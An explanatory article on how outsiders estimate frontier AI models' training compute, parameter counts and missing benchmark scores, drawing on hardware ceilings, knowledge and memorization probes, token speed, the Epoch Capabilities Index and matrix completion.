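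Suppose, hypothetically, that a model with 10^11 active parameters generates 10^13 tokens. If the developer trains it on all of them, the run uses 8 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer trains it on only a quarter, the average falls to 3.5 operations per parameter per generated token, and the total to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A forecaster would need to know how much text the model generated and how much of it the developer used, and developers rarely publish either figure.

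Hardware estimates are also less reliable for reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes text one token at a time, and its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the usual assumption of 30% to 50% utilization is probably too high. Two models trained on the same chips for the same number of days can differ quite a bit in total FLOP if reinforcement learning took up more of one model's training time.

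Reinforcement learning compute also grew too fast for old ratios of it to pretraining compute to stay useful. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Epoch AI inferred that this pace could not last much beyond a year, because each further increase would then multiply the whole training budget. It expected total training compute to start growing again.

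It is not always clear what to count in a model's training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, the small model's total could include the compute used to write that text, or a share of the large model's own training compute, or neither. Estimates for different models are comparable only if the forecaster applies the same rule to all of them.

### Ceilings from chips and power

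A ceiling doesn't require any knowledge of the model. Suppose that a developer has 500,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and runs them for 90 days at 35% utilization:

500,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

The speed is right for a recent Nvidia chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI rates one GB200 at 2.53 H100s, which is 5.0 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit and 2.5 × 10^15 in 16-bit. Other chips and formats change the answer by up to a factor of five:

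| Chip and format | Peak speed (operations a second) | Ceiling for 500,000 chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 5.0 × 10^15 | 6.8 × 10^27 |

None of these is a hard upper bound, because the developer might exceed 35% utilization or train for longer than 90 days. At 100% utilization, the GB200 figure in 16-bit is 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is an upper bound for any 90-day run in that format on those chips.

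Developers seldom publish chip counts either, but OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Converting power to a chip count requires knowing which chips are installed. Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200, including each chip's share of the surrounding equipment. At those rates, 1.9 GW could power about 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of purchases each year matched Nvidia's sales, after a short delay for installation, and estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

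Dividing OpenAI's cloud spending by the rental price of a chip gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the estimate based on power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI trusts the power estimates more, because spending is an annual total that has to be converted to a rate for a single date.

### From a company's compute to one run

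Company-wide compute is far larger than any one training run. These are Epoch AI's figures for the two companies that rent most of their chips:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute spending, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Cloud compute spending, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Power, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.19 million |
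| 90% interval | 1.25–2.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |

AI developers use a large part of their compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving its products and research and development (R&D), which includes training. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on reports in The Information that put 2025 training costs at $4.1 billion and imply another $2.7 billion for serving customers, so R&D took about 60% of the total.

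The 500,000 GB200s in the example are equivalent to 1.27 million H100s, or 73% of OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of 2025. A run of 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would have needed all of its research chips and a good part of those used to serve customers. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, similarly told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP in early 2025 would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

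Experiments take most of a developer's R&D compute. Multiplying the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chip count, training days and chip rental price gives a training cost of about $390 million. That is around 8% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, and GPT-4.5 was its largest known run of the period. The share is smaller for a mid-sized model. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, or 1% to 2% of its 2024 cloud bill. A forecaster who treated that whole bill as the cost of one training run would overestimate the model's compute by a factor of 50 to 100.

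Spending is also a weak guide to compute because the price per chip varies. At $2 an hour for an H100, 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilization, a dollar buys about 6.2 × 10^17 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which would buy 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP at that rate. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices had already risen about 30% that year, which would cut the ceiling to 4.8 × 10^27. It also describes Anthropic's deal to rent from xAI a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. At $2 an hour, that money would rent about 860,000 H100s. Outsiders can't tell whether the second data centre accounts for most of the deal or Anthropic is paying well above the market price.

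The 2025 figures show a similar mismatch. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI but had about 74% of its power capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its Amazon and Google chips may be cheaper. It also notes that the 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for investors. OpenAI may have had a reason to make the comparison favorable to itself, so I would use the figure only with a wide interval.

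A ceiling on training compute based on year-end capacity is too high if the run began earlier in the year. If capacity quadruples in a year, it was about 30% smaller three months before the year ended. The largest single site can also be a better guide to a run's compute than the company's total capacity, because training across several sites is less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Over 90 days at 35% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, the campus could perform 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

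### Working back from benchmark scores

Without usable evidence about a model or its hardware, a forecaster can estimate its training compute from how much other models needed to reach the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects benchmark results for models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve and takes the median.

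Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10^24, and 2.6 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25. It overestimates compute for efficiently trained models because they score well for the compute they used.

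Efficiency varies a great deal. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + 0.79 log₁₀ C + (release period) + (developer) + ε

Here y is the score as a fraction, C is training compute and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. When the equation is used to estimate compute from a score, small differences in score become large differences in compute. If a developer's tuning for this kind of question raised a model's score from 50% to 55%, the compute estimate would be 1.8 times as high.

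Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency matched those at the 10th with 41 times less compute. If the spread is symmetrical, an estimate of compute from this benchmark alone has an 80% interval of about a factor of 6 in either direction. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the difference was 186 times, which widens the interval to a factor of about 14. Epoch AI's smaller error is plausible because it combines several benchmarks and uses only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which gives some support to estimates for the largest models, though each estimate is still imprecise.

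Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about four depending on the method. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores, while its chip count and training time imply 2.6 × 10^26. The benchmark estimate could be too low because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently, or the hardware estimate could be too high because the cluster was smaller or less busy than it seemed. If the lower figure is right, it falls inside the interval for GPT-5, and it is much less certain which model used more compute.

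Epoch AI doesn't estimate training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models such as GPT-5, because they spend extra computation when they answer and so score higher than their training compute alone would predict. It also declined to make such an estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others in the comparison. Training methods had improved in the meantime, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

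### The circularity problem

Compute inferred from benchmark scores can't be used to test how scores depend on compute. If a forecaster assumes a curve relating the two, uses it to convert a score into a compute estimate and then plots the score against that estimate, the point lands on the curve whether or not the curve is right. Taking the median of estimates from several benchmarks scatters the points a little, but scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so most of the agreement with the curve still comes from having assumed it.

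Mixing such estimates with real data is harder to spot. Suppose that 70 models have independently measured compute and a forecaster adds 30 whose compute is estimated from the line fitted to those 70. If the 30 cover a similar range, the slope stays the same but its standard error shrinks by about 30%. The trend seems better established, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about it.

If a method assumes that a new model is as efficient as older ones, any improvement in training technique will show up in its estimates as extra compute. Anyone who uses those estimates to measure progress in technique will underestimate it, and will also overestimate how fast compute grew.

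Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores when they analyze how benchmarks relate to compute, and it records how it obtained each value so that they can. The exclusion matters most for the models with the most training compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP includes GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all with compute inferred from scores. Users also have to exclude estimates that combine scores with hardware evidence, such as the one for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The data of Mertens and colleagues also include GPT-4.5. OpenAI published neither its parameter count nor its number of training tokens, so its compute must be an outside estimate. If that estimate came from benchmark scores, that part of their result is circular too.

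## Estimating parameter counts from a model's behaviour and speed

The estimate of GPT-5's training compute started from a guess of 100 billion active parameters. Outsiders can improve on such guesses by asking a closed model obscure questions, having it continue famous books, or timing its output. A model's store of facts and memorized text depends mostly on its total parameters, while its speed depends mostly on its active parameters.

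### Factual knowledge

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which first appeared in April, estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can't work out the year a small town in Maine was founded the way it can work out a sum, so it must have stored the year in its parameters during training. Earlier experiments suggest that language models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and a founding year takes about 9 bits if it could fall anywhere in a 500-year range. A model that knows more such facts therefore needs more parameters, however well its developer trained it.

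This argument alone gives a lower limit too small to be useful. A model would need only about 6,300 parameters to store all 1,400 of Li's answers at 9 bits each. The questions are a small sample of what a model might know. Li estimates a model's size by comparing its score on them with the scores of models whose sizes are public.

GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from publication records of computer scientists. For the questions about computer scientists, the model has to name a researcher's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by trying them on six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, and tier 5 includes one about the founding year of Eliot, Maine. Tier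 7 has questions that no landmark model answered, such as which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada).

The revised version of the paper fits a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242

Here A is the average score across the tiers, as a fraction, and N is the total parameter count in billions. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, so log₁₀ N = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, or about 4.7 trillion parameters. Each extra percentage point in the score raises the parameter estimate by 16%.

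Li tested the line by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of estimates were within a factor of three. The 90% band is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Some errors were much larger. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times too high, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion.

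For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41%, so the estimate should be recorded as a total parameter count. At a fixed size, open models gain about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, because training methods improve. On Li's questions they gain 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a line fitted to older models should still work for newer ones.

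### The critique and the revision

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure circulated widely on Twitter. Two researchers writing as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that the result depended heavily on a step the paper had described incorrectly.

That version deducted a point for each wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so their averages on the hard tiers were often negative. According to the paper, negative tier averages were left unchanged, but the code raised them to zero. This raised the average score of models under 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, but that of models above 500 billion only from 0.51 to 0.57. The fitted line became flatter, so the same difference in score implied a larger difference in size. Ten extra points multiplied the size estimate by 4.8 with the floor at zero and by 2.3 without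 it.

Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. For one question, about which country contains Cape Simpson, the only accepted answer is Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two people with a substantial publication record.

| Model | First version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Revised version |
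|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion (3.2–29.0) | 1.5 trillion (0.26–8.3) | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion (1.8–15.8) | 1.4 trillion (0.25–8.0) | 1.6 trillion (0.50–5.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion (1.3–12.1) | 1.1 trillion (0.20–6.5) | 0.74 trillion (0.23–2.4) |

The ranges are 90% prediction intervals in trillions, and the Opus figures are for the models with reasoning switched on.

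Benjamin and Lawrence take the sixfold drop as a sign that the method is too sensitive to be relied on for closed models, and they don't present 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5. Their corrections loosened the fit to open models, widening the 90% band from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. For Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, the estimate went from three times too high to about 1.5 times too low. They did confirm that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of size and don't drift over time, and that total parameters predict scores better than active parameters do. They think part of this difference in predictive power is an artefact of the narrow range of active counts in the sample.

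Li accepted both criticisms. The revised version has no penalty for wrong answers, so no tier average can be negative, and it drops 89 ambiguous questions. Li argues for scoring without a penalty because it leaves nothing to tune. That is a good reason to choose the rule in advance, but it doesn't make the estimate correct. Li's sensitivity tests include several other penalties, with and without the floor, that fit the open models about as well (R² between 0.90 and 0.94). Under those settings, the estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion parameters. The published band is based on one scoring rule, so it excludes this uncertainty.

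### Refusals and the shortage of very large open models

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, but the share of tier 5 questions refused also rose from 15% to 85%. If the drop in score reflected size alone, Sonnet 4 would be about 22 times smaller than 3.7 Sonnet. A change in refusal policy is a much more likely explanation, although nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Sonnet 4 could still correctly answer the questions it refuses.

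The same problem affects Opus. With reasoning switched off, the estimates are 892 billion parameters for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li warns that the fall after 4.6 isn't evidence that the models shrank, because the later ones refuse more often, and recommends reading the estimates for such models as lower bounds. Penalizing wrong answers favours models that refuse over models that guess. With the heaviest penalty Li tried, and the floor in place, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

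The estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 is weak for a different reason, because it is about three times the size of the largest model used to fit the line. The only models near the top of the line are DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, and Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, at about 1 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also not a very reliable reference point, since it scores 17.3 points higher when it reasons before answering, enough to multiply a size estimate by 12.

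The extrapolated estimate for GPT-5.5 could be too low or too high. Once a model answers nearly all the easier questions, more parameters can add points only on the hardest tiers. If the curve flattens above a trillion parameters for this reason, the straight line underestimates GPT-5.5's parameter count. A line fitted only to mixture-of-experts models raises the estimate to 5.5 trillion. But if OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on unusually many obscure documents, the estimate is too high, as it was for Nemotron-70B.

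The estimate can be badly wrong when the model was used to build the test. Questions went into tier 6 because Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered them, so its score there is high by construction, and the first version of the paper estimated that the model had 41 trillion parameters. Li now leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the estimates.

### Memorized text

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on texts that almost every developer will have included in training, rather than on obscure facts. The 37 texts include *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each model is given fragments of 4 to 24 words and has to predict the next word. Larger models memorize more of these texts, so they get more of the words right.

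Each model answers 100 fragments at each of six lengths from each text, with five phrasings of the request. The answer counts as correct if any of the five produces the right word. Nikolić also uses four obscure, recently published texts to measure how well a model predicts words it is unlikely to have memorized, and records each accuracy both with and without that baseline subtracted. This gives 444 numbers per model. Principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates the models, reduces them to a single index z. A curve fitted to 19 open dense models, in which every parameter works on every token, then gives the size in billions:

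N = 41.18 e^(0.62z)

When Nikolić left out each of the 19 models in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For closed models, Nikolić therefore halves the estimate to get a lower bound.

A separate test compares two models by taking the difference between their average accuracies on each text. If neither model had an advantage, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test flips the signs at random many times and checks how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, Nikolić concludes that the more accurate model is larger. Among the 19 dense models, about 91% of such conclusions were right. The test then uses the size of the largest open dense model that a closed model beats as a lower bound on the closed model's size, and the final bound is the higher of the two results.

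The bounds held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tried, but some were very loose:

| Model | True size (billions) | Lower bound (billions) | Bound as share of true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 | 151 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 | 405 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 405 | 40% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 | 111 | 11% |

The method gives only lower bounds for closed models because most errors make a model look too small. A mixture-of-experts model can look smaller than it is because it uses only some of its parameters for each word. Later training can make a model forget books, and a filter against reproducing text can stop it from completing passages it remembers. Reasoning before answering could instead raise accuracy and make a model look too large, so Nikolić tests only models that can run without it.

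Before halving, the estimate for WizardLM-2 was 302 billion parameters, 1.7 times its true size, although Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't look larger than a dense model with the same total. The bound held only because of the safety factor, so it isn't a mathematical certainty. It held in all sixteen tests, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

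For closed models, the method gives lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Sonnet 4.6, 217 billion for GPT-5.3 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The direct comparison can't give a bound above 405 billion, because that is the size of the largest dense model in the set. Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all reach this limit, so their equal bounds don't show that they are the same size.

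GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 share a lower bound of 111 billion parameters because both beat the same open model of that size. If a bound can be anywhere from 11% to 86% of the true size, GPT-5.4 could be several times larger than GPT-4.1. The shared bound therefore doesn't support Nikolić's inference that OpenAI has stopped increasing its parameter counts.

The two memory-based methods sometimes disagree about whether a newer model is larger or smaller than its predecessor. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Haiku 4.5, Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while Li's estimate falls by more than half. Nikolić attributes the fall to Li's penalty on wrong answers, but the estimate still falls in the revised version, which has no penalty. A better explanation is that the newer model refuses to answer more often.

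### Speed

To generate a token, the chips have to read from memory every parameter that the model uses for it. If reading is what limits the speed, then

active parameters = memory traffic per second / (tokens per second × bytes per parameter).

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second for one user, and its chips together read 4 to 4.5 terabytes of parameters a second. The chips then read 80 to 90 gigabytes per token. That is 80 to 90 billion active parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 160 to 180 billion at 4 bits each. An outsider can measure the tokens per second but usually has to guess the number of bits per parameter and how fast the chips read parameters, which depends on how many chips share the work.

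Servers can generate tokens for many users at once, which is called batching. The chips read a dense model's parameters once per step and use them for everyone, so the formula still works with a single user's speed. Using the server's total output makes the estimate far too low. With 64 users at 50 tokens a second each, the total is 3,200 tokens a second, and the 8-bit estimate falls to about 1.3 billion parameters.

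In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses a small part of the model, but different users' tokens need different parameters. A step that serves several users may therefore have to read most of the model, so the 80 to 90 GB could be closer to the total size than to the active size. The chips also spend time doing arithmetic and reading stored data about each user's conversation, so an estimate that attributes all of the time to reading parameters makes the active count too high.

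Speculative decoding causes an error in the opposite direction. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If each pass produces 2.5 tokens on average, 50 tokens a second requires only 20 passes a second, and each pass can read 200 to 225 GB. The same observed speed would then imply 200 to 225 billion active parameters at 8 bits, or 400 to 450 billion at 4 bits.

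Li says parameter counts estimated from speed and price are uncertain by more than a factor of two, because hardware, batching, number format and serving software vary. In this example, the number format alone accounts for a factor of two. A developer can also change any of these without changing the model, so a doubling in speed doesn't show that the parameter count has halved.

### Musk's figures for Claude

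In April 2026, Elon Musk gave figures for the sizes of Anthropic's Claude models. He is in a position to know how large his own company's Grok models are, but he is an outsider to Anthropic. He also has an interest in Claude seeming very large, because a smaller Grok with similar scores would then look efficient.

How much weight Musk's figures deserve depends on where he got them. Someone who had worked at Anthropic might have told him, which would make them new evidence. His engineers might have estimated them from Claude's speed and price, in which case they are subject to the errors described above. Or he might have been repeating a number already circulating. Li's paper came out the same month and estimated 5.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 and 1.7 trillion for Sonnet 4.6, so a forecaster should check the exact dates before counting the two as separate sources. Even if Musk spoke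 first, they may not be independent, because an author who has already seen a figure may be less inclined to question a result that matches it.

Agreement between the sources would also prove little, because the estimates are so wide. Any total between 503 billion and 5.1 trillion fits Li's revised band for Opus 4.6, and any total above 433 billion fits Nikolić's bound. Li's and Nikolić's results aren't fully independent, because both measure what a model has memorized. Unusual training data or a stronger tendency to refuse could skew both.

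### Entries for the table

None of these results is a hard bound. For GPT-5.5, different scoring rules give estimates from 2.2 to 4.9 trillion parameters, a range with a geometric midpoint of 3.3 trillion and a half-width of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Li's band adds 0.51. A factor of three, or 0.48, is a reasonable but subjective allowance for extending the line so far beyond the open models. If the errors are independent, they combine to 0.72 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5.2 either way.

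For Opus 4.7, refusals make the top of Li's 90% interval meaningless, so only the bottom is useful. It serves as a 95% lower limit, because 5% of the probability lies below it. Nikolić's bound for Opus 4.6 deserves about 90% confidence, because the validation included few models.

The estimate from the invented speed example needs a wide interval. The low end below assumes that parameters are 8-bit and that half the memory traffic was for something other than the active parameters. The high end assumes 4-bit parameters and speculative decoding. Musk's figures get an interval of a factor of ten in either direction until someone establishes their origin, and they can be listed as total parameters only if his wording supports it.

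| Model | Quantity | Interval (parameters) | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Total | [6.3 × 10^11, 1.7 × 10^13] | 90% credible | Li, revised 2026, widened |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Total | [2.3 × 10^11, ∞) | 95% lower limit | Li, revised 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Total | [4.3 × 10^11, ∞) | 90% lower limit | Nikolić, May 2026 |
| Speed example (invented) | Active | [4 × 10^10, 4.5 × 10^11] | 90% credible | Measured speed, guessed hardware |
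| Claude models | Total, if stated | One-tenth to ten times the stated figure | 90% credible | Musk, April 2026 |

Only the speed estimate can go directly into the parameter-and-token formula for training compute. To use any of the other estimates, a forecaster would first have to estimate the model's share of active parameters, which ranges from about 4% in Inkling to 100% in a dense model.

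## Reconstructing missing and capped benchmark scores

Because each developer chooses which benchmark scores to release, a table of models against benchmarks is mostly empty. Benchmarks differ too much in difficulty for a forecaster to fill a gap with the average of the model's other scores. In data from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini got 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

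A blank cell could stand for any score, since the developer may have withheld the result or nobody may have run the test. The forecaster can fill it by estimating the score. A score of 100% right-censors the model's ability, giving only a lower bound, as GPT-4's top mark in the biology exam did. The forecaster then needs to use that bound or find results from a harder test. A score of 0% left-censors the ability, giving only an upper bound.

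### Capability, difficulty and slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles the statistics that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

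score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes all at once, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the published ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the possible combinations. This is enough because models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

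The scale is arbitrary because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose a model has an ECI of 155 and no published ARC-AGI score. Then α(C − D) is 0.21 × (155 − 145.4) = 2.02, and the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.02)), or 88%. The last row of this table applies the same formula to both benchmarks, and the other rows are Epoch AI's.

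| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 155 (invented model) | 68% | 88% |

If the model's ECI has a 90% interval of 153 to 157, the expected ARC-AGI score runs from 83% to 92%. The actual score could still fall outside that range, because individual models' scores scatter around the curve.

The fitted curves of Ho and colleagues explain an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The curves were fitted to these same scores, so they will probably be less accurate at predicting missing ones.

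A single capability number also hides specialization. Ho and colleagues found that their formula underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and overestimates Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If the formula is used to fill in a missing coding score for a Claude model, the estimate is likely to be too low.

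### Matrix completion

Matrix completion fills in missing scores using patterns across the whole table and can allow for more than one kind of ability. Film-recommendation systems use it to predict how viewers would rate films they haven't seen.

A simple way to estimate a missing score uses two models and two tests. Suppose an old model scored 60% on test A and 90% on test B, and a new model scored 80% on test A but has no reported score on test B. Adding the same 20-point gain on test B would give an impossible 110%. The usual remedy is to add the gain in logits instead, where the logit is ln(p / (1 − p)) and p is the score as a fraction. On test A the logit rose from 0.41 to 1.39, a gain of 0.98. Adding 0.98 to the old model's logit on test B, 2.20, gives 3.18, which converts back to an estimated score of 96%.

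In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 4,493 public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which fill only 7.6% of the table. After merging near-duplicates, they kept the models with at least 15 scores and the benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the smaller table. Their main accuracy figures for predicting missing scores come from this smaller table, so the same accuracy may not hold for the rarely tested models and benchmarks they removed.

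Their predictor, BenchPress, starts with an average level, an adjustment for each model and an adjustment for each benchmark, much like the two-model example. It then adds two products:

predicted logit = average + model adjustment + benchmark adjustment + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

Here u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. BenchPress puts each benchmark's logits on a common scale before fitting and reverses the scaling afterwards.

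Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two products after varying the number of underlying dimensions in a similar method, because two gave the smallest error on scores they had hidden. Two dimensions also explained 91% to 98% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. The hidden-score test is better evidence because those parts are small. One has 42 models but only 4 benchmarks, and another has 13 benchmarks but only 6 models. The main dimension is general capability, which resembles C in the ECI formula. The other separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search, and could capture some of the specialization that a single capability number misses.

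BenchPress was tested by hiding a random half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. A few misses were very large, so a 90% interval could be considerably wider than the roughly 11 points either way implied by a normal distribution with that median error (a standard deviation of 6.8 points). BenchPress therefore calculates a separate 90% interval for each prediction.

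Forecasters usually want scores for new models, which are harder to predict than randomly missing scores. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores using only five of the model's own scores and a table that predated its release. The median error was 4.83 points, hardly worse than for random gaps. Some of this error comes from the data, since running the same benchmark with different testing software can move a score by more than 5 points, and the table mixes developers' own results with those of outside testers.

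All these tests hide published scores, so they can't show how well the method would predict scores that a developer chose to withhold. If developers tend to withhold bad results, the predictions will tend to be too high. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, point out that classical methods assume values are missing at random. They trained a neural network on artificial tables, including some in which the chance of hiding a value depended on the value itself. Across four collections of benchmark results, the network beat a standard regression method on two, including an earlier BenchPress table, and lost on the other two. Such training should help most when the artificial pattern of hiding resembles how developers withhold scores, which outsiders can't observe.

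### What the Bayesian ECI changed

Epoch AI announced a Bayesian version of the ECI on 4 November 2026 that kept the same logistic formula. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) give better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change.

The older index already had intervals. Epoch AI had put OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, for example, with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0. But the original fit by Ho and colleagues produced one best value for each quantity. Their error bars showed how far they could move a value before the overall misfit grew by 5%, so the bars measured sensitivity and had no stated probability of containing the true value.

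The Bayesian method produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

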